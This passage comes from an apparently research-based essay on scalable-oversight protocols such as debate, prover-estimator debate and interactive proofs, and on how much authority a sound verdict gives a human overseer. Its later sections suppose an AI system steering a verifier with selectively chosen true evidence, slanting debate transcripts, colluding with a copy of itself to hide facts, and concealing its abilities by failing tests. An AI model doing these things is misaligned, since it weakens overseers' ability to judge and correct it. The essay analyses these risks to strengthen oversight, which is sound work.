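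The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to block them. Some dodged questions, so the team required explicit claims and objections. Others exploited ambiguous words, so the team introduced cross-examination. Since a person can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in place of a saved copy of the debater. Even after all the rule changes, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

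A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but cannot reliably tell which unless it can factor the number.

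Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Her first statement is wrong if A is false, and her second is wrong if A is true. She then defends each statement in the same way, using new statements B and C, which gives four statements, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 statements. Bob knows one of them is false, but he has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming it.

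The judge can't solve this by taking Bob's word that a mistake exists, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a debater who insists it has a flaw, and spot checks that almost never find an error. Requiring Bob to find the flaw to win lets obfuscated falsehoods succeed, but dropping that requirement would make every long and delicate true argument fail.

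In one honest physics argument, the largest gap between the two sides' estimates for any single step was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that debate between limited systems could be trusted only when checking random parts of an argument would probably expose a flaw. That requires an argument to be short, or to stay correct unless it contains many errors. Debaters who run in polynomial time can settle only claims in MA, the class of claims with a written proof of polynomial length that a randomised checker can verify. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. The 2018 theorem remains correct, since a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048.

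Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. The new finding was that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano thought they could do so for every physics problem they had studied, and published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. This was their judgement as experienced debaters, not a measured rate. According to a reply under their post, they had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts. In 2025 Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe would not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters could have drawn on more independent lines of evidence.

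### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prevent obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step. Bob runs the same calculation, using his own predictions of how people would answer, and points to the first place where his version differs from Alice's. The judge checks that step. Alice can no longer just state that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, because she would have to write out an argument in steps that a person could check.

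In doubly efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, people have to answer only a small, constant number of questions, however long the calculation is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for questions on which people's judgements differ. In their example, a researcher asks for an analysis of all the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob challenges her prediction, so the judge asks a number of people whether they see such a flaw. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them do, and otherwise Bob wins.

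The protocol requires that if each of these probabilities shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final verdict shifts by less than K points. The number of human answers needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the calculation. For K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though the aim was to prove that a fixed number suffices, not to find the smallest one. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of such debates, and repetition can increase this share. The team also wrote a slightly different version of this theorem for the proof checker Lean.

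The main drawback is that the method requires a complete written argument. In 2018 the hope was that debaters could explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write down. With this method, someone with enough time could read the whole argument and check it without a debate. The method saves a great deal of human reading, but it only works for conclusions that have a complete argument of manageable length.

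### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe rounds that go as follows:

1. Alice divides the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim to examine next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
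4. Alice divides that sub-claim in turn, and Bob estimates the new parts.

Alice gains points from Bob if his new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points to him if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. To score well, Alice has to pick a sub-claim about which Bob is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error there will probably be about 0.01. Bob therefore wins without finding the flaw, because Alice doesn't know where it is either.

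A dishonest Bob could attack a true argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every part. The protocol therefore requires Alice to have a stable decomposition, a way of dividing the claim so that small errors in the sub-claims do not change the verdict. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a conclusion requires ten sub-claims all to be true. If exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each sub-claim has only a 10 per cent chance of being false but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 10.

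Only completeness depends on stability. If an honest Alice has a stable decomposition and can answer its sub-claims correctly, she is guaranteed a certain expected score. Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's expected score below that level, even if her decomposition is unstable and obfuscated. When no stable decomposition is available, the protocol rejects true arguments along with false ones.

The soundness guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly efficient debate. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice can get away with lying on some of them. For every strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob can counter it, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The proof builds Bob's strategy by correcting it step by step, which requires the true answers at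 every step. Nobody could run this process, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him.

Bob's work also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly at equilibrium if certain conditions nearly always hold, including stability and Alice's ability to answer the sub-claims. With three levels of sub-claims and ρ = 4, each of these two conditions may fail on only about one question in 25,600.

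The main theorem contained an error when it first appeared in June 2025. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead. They joined the paper as authors, and the corrected version is dated 23 July 2026.

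Barnes had already questioned how much the protocol achieved. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her view, completeness had always been the problem, because rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Her criticism also applies to the corrected theorem.

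In the same discussion, Irving said that the debaters must have similar abilities and that Bob must know what Alice knows. Two copies of one model might satisfy this. If Alice were a stronger model, she might steer the debate toward arguments that Bob could not defend against, so a weaker system could not simply take Bob's place, even if people trusted it more.

### Checking arguments that tolerate errors

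*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and answers yes or no to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. A person judges the last sub-claim picked.

Their example is a survey of 99 papers, in which a claim counts as true if most of the papers are sound and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 1 in 4, of finding a false answer. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false answer could create the majority, and Bob would have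 to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers Alice counts in support (of 99) | Fewest false answers if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column shows fractional block sensitivity, which equals the stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate when Alice's answers are correct. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, for a sum of 66/17, or about 3.9.

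Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have total weight at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, however Alice has arranged them.

The rules set a limit on ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. She would lose with 50 even if she were right about every paper, unless she found a more robust argument for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step should not depend on any single judgement.

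Deciding whether a paper is sound may itself require a debate, so the process repeats. Three levels of 99 sub-claims each produce about 970,000 basic claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, one run catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim never loses a run, so a single loss justifies rejecting her claim. After 300 runs, the chance of catching a false claim is about 99 per cent, and people have judged 300 basic claims instead of 970,000. Each extra level multiplies the number of runs needed by about four, so ten levels would take about 4.8 million runs for the same confidence.

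The guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, the best policy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has neither property. With q = 99 sub-claims in a round, its overhead factor of 2³ᵠ would exceed 10⁸⁹.

In the survey, Bob only has to do a short calculation and make a random draw, which an ordinary computer program could do. The judge would then no longer need a capable opponent for protection, and soundness would hold against every possible Alice, much as it does in the graph protocol. This makes debate similar to the single-prover spot checks of Chen and colleagues. A computation that is 1 per cent robust by their definition has a ρ of at most 100. Their protocol needs a full description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice divide the problem during the debate.

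### The limit of a black-box judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can ask far fewer questions. Suppose that every division in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that the argument has d levels, and that no basic question appears twice. A checker that is wrong with probability at most δ must then ask the oracle at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and an error probability of 1 per cent, that is 63 questions, compared with the protocol's 300. The bound applies even if an honest Bob helps the checker and the checker can see the entire argument.

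The proof resembles the one by Barbara and colleagues for single-prover protocols, but it reverses a set of answers instead of just one. The checker will probably never look at these answers.

The lower bound is consistent with doubly efficient debate, where a person may answer only one question, because it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In practice, Bob answers his own questions by predicting what a person would say. Doubly efficient debate moves almost all of the checking from people to Bob, who still has to work through the whole argument, which in the survey example means all 970,000 basic claims.

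For an argument in which every part must be true, ρ equals the number of parts, and the bound rules out any real saving. Long proofs, contracts and searches for a single back door all have this form. To do better, a protocol would have to use something about human judgement besides people's answers to individual questions. The proof of IP = PSPACE does this by working with the verifier's formula, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like code. They leave open whether some milder assumption would help.

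Barnes suggests using what the debaters understand. A mathematician who knows why a primality test works can quickly see whether a proposed lemma about it is wrong, but nobody has a similar intuition about the factors of RSA-2048. A protocol that could distinguish these cases could accept some long and delicate arguments, because a capable Bob would have found any flaw. No one has yet designed such a protocol, and Barnes notes that it would still leave out anything a model knows but cannot support with an argument people understand.

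## Whether a sound verdict is an authoritative one

Even perfect soundness would leave some decisions to the prover. This holds even if we assume more than any theorem guarantees, namely that no prover can ever get a false claim accepted and that the person never makes a mistake in following the protocol.

### The case for human authority

If the claim is fixed and false, neither eloquence nor detailed knowledge of this person's weaknesses helps the prover. Few people who rely on experts have this much protection. A persuasive surgeon, for example, can talk a patient into a needless operation.

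The person also controls the conversation. As the verifier, they toss the coins and ask the questions. If the prover stalls or breaks the rules, the verifier rejects the claim without having to find a flaw in it, so the prover gains nothing by trying to exhaust the verifier.

Debate theory strengthens the case, because in much of it human judgements define what counts as correct. A contract is acceptable if a specified calculation returns "yes" when it runs on people's answers. The theory includes no way to overrule those answers, so if the lawyer finds clause 10 unacceptable, then it is, even if the AI system knows far more law.

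This argument works only when the person supplies the standard, as a customer does when picking a paint colour, because they can't be mistaken about which colour they prefer. If the customer instead judges by eye whether the paint contains lead, they are trying to detect a fact that doesn't depend on them, and they can be wrong. One contract can involve both roles, since the client's wishes settle whether a delivery date is convenient, but not whether a court would enforce the penalty for missing it. The theorems apply to both roles in the same way and guarantee only that the verdict matches the human answers. When the person is detecting a fact, the verdict is therefore only as reliable as their judgment.

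Even a person who supplies the standard usually answers small questions, and some procedure then combines the answers. In the debates that Li and colleagues describe, the prover Alice chooses how to divide the claim. A client might accept each of 40 clauses but still refuse the contract, for example because several notice periods, each reasonable alone, together prevent the client from leaving for six years. If "acceptable" means that the client accepts every clause, a sound protocol will correctly approve this contract. Whoever wrote that definition decided how the client's answers determine the verdict.

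### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to make precise the distinction between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent, such as a manager, to find a project. There are at least three possible projects, which all look alike at first, and some are so bad that a principal who knew nothing more would choose none of them.

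Both sides then do some research. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims agree. Before she pays for her research, her expected payoff is

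EB + (1 − E)eαB.

For a person overseeing a much more capable system, E might be 0.05 and e might be 0.95. The principal then decides 5 per cent of cases from her own knowledge. She relies on the agent's proposal in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. In the remaining 5 per cent or so, neither knows anything, and nothing happens. The principal has formal authority throughout, since she can always overrule the agent. But she approves his proposals because αB is better than nothing, so he has real authority in about 90 per cent of cases.

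How well she does under this arrangement depends almost entirely on α. She gets 95 per cent of B if the two share all their aims, 50 per cent if α is 0.5, and 14 per cent if α is 0.1.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify immediately and without effort, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A sound protocol turns the agent's soft information into hard information, which protects the principal from harmful proposals. Suppose the agent's preferred proposal would gain her 10 in six cases out of ten and lose her 20 in the other four. If she can't tell these cases apart, accepting his proposals loses her 2 on average, so she should ignore them all. If she can verify each one, she blocks the bad ones and gains 6 on average. Soundness can therefore make it worthwhile to employ an agent she doesn't trust at all.

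However, the formula above is the same whether information is hard or soft. It already assumes that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the principal, so she approves it in either case. Verifying one proposal doesn't raise E, because she learns nothing about the projects he left out. It also doesn't bring his aims closer to hers. In the model, the agent chooses which projects' payoffs to report. If he knows of three that would gain her 9, 5 and 1, and he prefers the last, he can show her only that one, prove that it is worth 1, and get it approved.

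She can reply by requiring proof that no other project on the list is worth more to her, instead of asking "Is this project worth having?" Because the proof system is sound, an informed agent could then get only her favourite approved, and she would receive 95 per cent of B whatever his aims.

This reply is the best argument for the authority of a sound verifier, but it needs several things that soundness doesn't supply. The principal needs a complete list of options, and if the agent draws up the list, he can leave off the one she would prefer. She also has to refuse a decent project when the agent won't prove that it is the best one, even if approving it would leave her better off in the short term. And the claim is hard to check when it depends on human judgement. A single better alternative makes "None of 1,000 alternatives is better" false, just as a single wrong passage falsifies the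 claim that all 1,000 passages of a contract are right. Li and colleagues' lower bound rules out substantially reducing the work of checking such claims if human judgement is a black box, so she would need a capable rival to the agent to look for a better option.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. They mention company directors and thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished, and then usually have to approve it. An overseer who sees an AI system's plan only when it is ready to run could easily be in the same position.

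### Steering with true evidence

An informed party can also steer a decision by choosing what to find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but he must by law report the full results honestly.

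With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. A thorough investigation would lead her to convict the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for this judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

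The prosecutor has told no lies. The judge knows how and why he designed the test, and she draws the correct inference from each result. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100 (the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits). She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation has helped only the prosecutor.

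A stricter standard of proof reduces the prosecutor's influence. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90 per cent sure, he could get just over three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, and the conviction rate would fall to about 33 per cent. The claim that she checks matters even more. A sound protocol for "the test incriminated this defendant" would approve all 60 cases, because the claim is true in all of them, while one for "this defendant is guilty" would approve at most 30. The prosecutor benefits because the claim the judge can verify differs from the question she has to decide.

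*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the corresponding argument about AI oversight. In its example, two debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe, and one of them also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater can prove it using evidence that also points towards maintenance failures. The verdict is then correct, but the debater has promoted a conclusion that nobody asked it to defend. Because a debate usually has many winning arguments, a rule that rewards winning doesn't determine which of them the judge will hear.

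Holland and colleagues prove that a debater in doubly efficient debate can slant its reports by less than the protocol's tolerance, keep nearly the same chance of winning, and reveal more about the side issue with every round. Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a slant that persists over many rounds, but it requires more work from the verifier.

They measure the information in a transcript but don't test whether a human reader would notice it or change their mind. Someone who learns true facts about the bridge's maintenance may simply be better informed. Selection can also be useful, since no one has time to read everything. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies firms and political campaigns and finds that selection can benefit both the sender and the receiver, depending on competition and on how wary the receiver is.

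The risk is greater when the same person supplies the standard for later verdicts. The theorems assume a fixed oracle, but people revise their views in response to what they read. Holland and colleagues note that an interaction can verify the right claim and still influence the person's later judgements. If hundreds of true but one-sided examples had gradually changed a lawyer's idea of a fair clause, a sound protocol would still match the lawyer's revised answers.

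*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that the model's replies can also steer the person's questions. In the graph protocol, the verifier's coin flips determine the questions, but in an ordinary conversation people base their next question on the last answer. The paper therefore requires its error bound to hold after every possible history of the dialogue. This protects the verdict, but the model still influences which topics come up.

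### Sceptical readers and rival informants

Economists have a well-known reply to worries about selective evidence, which is that readers can assume any withheld evidence is unfavourable. Suppose an AI system checks a company against ten laws and is biased towards making the company look law-abiding. It can withhold results but can't falsify them. If the reader treats every missing result as a violation, the system gains nothing by withholding a good result and can't hide a bad one by leaving it out.

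This reader has to know that there are ten laws, that the system has checked them all, and that its objective is to make the company look good. If its objective were to make the company look bad, a missing result would suggest compliance. If an eleventh law applies that the reader has never heard of, they won't notice that a result is missing.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out when such scepticism is enough. A decision maker who thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant issues and the informants' preferences may not need competing informants. For one who lacks these advantages, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for the decision maker's ignorance if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

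Human readers are often less sceptical than they ideally would be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose private information or stay silent. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. Someone overseeing a far more capable system may seldom get such feedback, because it requires learning later what the system left out.

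Debate therefore has to rely mainly on opposed interests, and its scoring makes the debaters' interests completely opposed over who wins. One of them gains by revealing a hidden fact that would change the verdict, but neither gains by revealing a fact that wouldn't, even if the judge would like to know it. Two copies of one model might even share an interest in keeping such a fact hidden. In the bridge debate, the opponent has a reason to attack the claim that the bridge is unsafe, but it has no reason to correct a misleading impression about maintenance unless the correction would help it win.

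### Correct verdicts without reasons

A person can reach a correct verdict without learning why it is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 1985 that this can be a design goal. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true. More precisely, the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without the prover's help. The graph protocol has this property for a verifier that follows the rules, because such a verifier already knows every correct reply.

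*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives an example from occupational health. An AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to verify this without seeing the records, but the conclusion depends on a physician's judgement. The paper proves that such secrecy is sometimes impossible, even with debate, but digital signatures offer a way around this. If the physician digitally signs each answer, the system can prove that genuine answers support its conclusion, and the employer learns nothing else. The employer can check the proof quickly, without needing an honest opponent or a robust computation. However, everyone must trust the signer, and the method doesn't save the physician any time, because the system needs a signed answer to every medical question.

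The employer in this example can act on a correct verdict without knowing the reasons for it, and many people in authority do the same. Judges, for example, rely on laboratory tests that they couldn't carry out or explain. But reasons help people see when they should have asked a different question. If the employee is fit only while taking a drug that the physician plans to stop next month, the employer would want to ask about next month, but wouldn't learn from a zero-knowledge proof that there was any need to.

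One advantage of keeping the reasons hidden is that it can stop the prover from steering the verifier. In the graph protocol, any accepted conversation contains only letters the verifier already knew, so even a malicious prover has no room for a slanted remark. The less the prover can add to a conversation, the less it can influence or teach the verifier. When the answer depends on human judgement, some checks have to show the person evidence unless someone signs the answers, and the prover will often choose that evidence.

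### How much control a veto gives

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) compares the power to approve or reject with two other forms of control. In its model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only a strong AI system knows this number, and it prefers an action that is higher by some bias b. The weaker human overseer knows b, and their loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one.

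In the simplest arrangement, the overseer either lets the system act freely or imposes a fixed action of 1/2. The fixed action has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. In the second, the overseer limits which actions the system may take. If the system's bias is 0.2, for example, the best limit is a cap at 0.8. In the third, the overseer sets the system's rewards and penalises high actions just enough to cancel the bias. The table shows the human's average loss when the overseer has no bias of its own.

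| System's bias | Approve or reject | Limits on actions | Control of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |

The veto caps the loss at 1/12, but it does not correct a bias of up to about 0.29. The overseer knows the system is biased and approves it anyway, because rejecting it would lead to a larger loss. Like Aghion and Tirole's principal, an overseer with only a veto has to accept whatever is better than the fallback.

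The overseer in this model judges the system, not its individual actions, so a sound protocol for checking actions would give the overseer an additional tool. If a system with a bias of 0.2 had to prove that its action was within 0.1 of the right one, it would choose an action exactly 0.1 too high, and the loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. The system would still deviate as far as the claim allowed. A more precise claim would leave it less room to deviate, provided the system could prove it.

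Stronger powers are dangerous if the overseer is also biased. If the overseer wants actions 0.1 too high, even a veto no longer keeps losses below the earlier ceiling, because the overseer will approve systems with a bias of up to about 0.41, at a loss of 0.16. Control of rewards lets this overseer impose its own preference every time, at a constant loss of 0.01. Which arrangement is best depends on how often the system is biased. If its bias is 0.3 in some fraction of cases and zero in the rest, the human does best with a veto when that fraction is below about 9 per cent, with limits on actions between 9 and 12 per cent, and with control of rewards above that.

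Bergemann and colleagues also show that the human can get the right action every time by writing a suitable menu of reward schedules in advance, knowing only a bound on the overseer's bias. Each schedule cancels one possible bias of the system and offers a tempting reward for two extreme actions. The system takes those actions only if the overseer has picked the wrong schedule, and the overseer dislikes them so much that it picks the right one. The result depends on a deliberately simple model in which the overseer knows the system's bias exactly and everyone's preferences fit one formula. Within that model, whoever writes the menu has more control than either the overseer or the system.

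Whoever writes an oversight protocol also decides whose judgement serves as the oracle, how fragile an argument may be before the judge rejects it, and what the exact claim is. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, someone has to choose the formal statement. If an AI system wrote the rules and they are sound, a person who applies them can be sure of the answer to the question the system chose, but that may not be the question the person wanted answered.

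### True claims that nobody proves

Under soundness, the default is to reject a claim, and whether that is cautious depends on how the claim is worded. A failed proof keeps a bridge closed if the claim is "this bridge is safe", but keeps it open if the claim is "this bridge is unsafe". If no one can prove either claim for 30 out of 100 bridges, the person who chooses the wording decides whether those 30 are open or closed.

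For exact questions this needn't happen. If a yes-or-no question is in PSPACE, its opposite is too, so a willing prover with enough computing power can prove whichever answer is true. It can happen when the question is vaguer or the prover weaker. An argument may be too fragile for the protocol, or the system may know something it can't explain in terms people understand. The evidence may also be spread over many observations that share the same sources of error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on such fuzzy tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Twenty reports of cracks in a bridge are much weaker evidence if the inspectors all used the same faulty instrument than if they worked separately. A debate that checks one report at a time could miss the difference.

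A system may also withhold a proof on purpose. In Bergemann and colleagues' general model, a system can conceal an ability but can't fake one. In one application, the human tests a system and then decides what it may do. If more capable systems are also less biased, the human can do as well as if they knew each system's ability and bias, because capable systems gain by showing what they can do and less capable ones can't imitate them. If more capable systems are more biased, testing is useless, because the capable ones can pass as weak. The human then does best to give every system the same permissions. Soundness doesn't help here, because it guards against accepting false claims, not against a system hiding its ability by failing a test.

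How much a refusal matters depends on what the person can do without the prover. Arthur could drop his plan to marry off the knights and lose little. A hospital that could no longer treat patients without an AI system's proposals would have the same right to reject them, but it would lose a great deal by doing so. In the model above, the fallback was worth −1/12 to the human. The worse the fallback is, the more bias a sensible overseer will approve.

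### The authority that soundness confers

When a person fixes a claim in advance, soundness gives them a veto that no prover can get around if the claim is false. The prover can still choose which true claim to put forward from those it can prove, which proof to give, and whether to give one at all. The veto's authority therefore depends on how many acceptable claims the question allows. "Are these two graphs different?" allows at most one, which the prover can only prove or fail to prove, while "Propose a contract that I would accept" may allow millions for the prover to choose from.

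To have more than a veto, the person must decide what the protocol is for. They must choose the questions and the exact wording of the claims, including claims about the alternatives, and either write the rules or be able to change them. To find out what the prover has left out, they also need enough knowledge themselves or help from someone with opposed interests. Finally, they need an acceptable fallback for when the prover doesn't produce a proof. Without these, they can be right about every claim they approve while the system, in practice, decides what happens.

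## Theory for verifiers who make mistakes

Theorists model a fallible person in two ways. In the debate theorems and the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, an algorithm verifies the claim and occasionally asks a person for a judgement, and the person's answers define what is correct. In other work, the person is the verifier, the claim is true or false regardless of anyone's opinion, and the person can get a check wrong.

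A test by Guan and colleagues illustrates how much authority an oracle has. Their oracle is an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. The computation runs the classifier on many such sets of pixels and reports whether most of the guesses are, say, 5. If the classifier usually mistakes one writer's 3 for a 5, then "5" is the correct result of the computation, and the protocol will confirm it.

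*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, gives a theory for people who try to detect a fact, such as whether paint contains lead, and sometimes fail.

### A review made of fallible checks

In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. An organiser who can't check everything in one sitting reviews it as follows:

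1. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. The claim, the schedule and the records it relies on then stay fixed, and a revised schedule needs a new review.
2. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random from the list and asks the model for the relevant entries.
3. The organiser compares those entries with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails, and the organiser rejects the claim at once.
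4. Each passed check multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by a fixed factor.
5. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the soundness error they are willing to tolerate. For an error of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. If the organiser runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim.

The factor depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly. With J requirements, at least one of them broken, q is 1 − 1/J. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the organiser does a check correctly. A false claim fails whenever the organiser does the check properly and the check exposes the fault, so its chance of passing is at most

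q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄.

The soundness proof treats the score like a gambler's money. If the claim is false, the gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each round. With probability at most q̄ the money grows by a factor of 1/q̄, and otherwise it is all lost, so on average it never grows. The gambler can turn £1 into £20 at most one time in 20, because a higher success rate would make the average more than £1. By the same argument, a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most δ. This holds however the prover adapts its answers, provided the values of q and c hold after every possible conversation.

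A true claim has to pass every round. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If reaching the threshold takes K passes, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ, or the corresponding product if a and c vary between rounds. Completeness therefore depends on the model's reliability, while soundness holds for any model.

### The cost of small slips

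If one of the list's ten requirements is broken, a random check passes with probability 0.9. An organiser who makes no mistakes needs 29 passes to bring the chance of missing the broken requirement below 5 per cent, since 0.9²⁸ is just above 5 per cent and 0.9²⁹ is just below it.

If the organiser does 99 per cent of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.901 and 29 passes are still enough. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 0.99²⁹, or about 75 per cent, even if the model always answers adequately. If the model also fails one time in 100, that chance falls to 56 per cent. The table gives the figures for other error rates, assuming the model always answers adequately.

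| Checks done correctly | Passes needed for a 5% error | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

These guarantees assume the worst case, where every slip passes a false claim or fails a true one. An organiser whose slips were all lenient would accept every true claim. But an organiser who doesn't know whether the slips are lenient or strict can make no more than about one slip in 566 checks and still accept at least 95 per cent of true claims.

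The organiser would do better here to check each of the ten requirements once. With the same 1 per cent slip rate, they would accept a true claim at least 90 per cent of the time and a false one at most 1 per cent of the time, with about a third of the work. A longer list doesn't help random checking, because keeping the error to 5 per cent still takes about three times as many draws as there are requirements.

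A larger example from Zhang and colleagues shows how quickly the guarantee can become useless. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, and the organiser does 90 per cent of checks correctly. Only a fifth of the checks are drawn at random, because the organiser wants to use the rest to follow up whatever looks suspicious in the conversation. The model might have steered those other checks, so they don't count towards the guarantee. The score then requires 1,663 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is below one in 10⁷⁶. Even if every check were random, the score would require 332 passes. The method would still be sound with only 20 rounds, but the organiser would reject every schedule.

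### Many small checks or one large one

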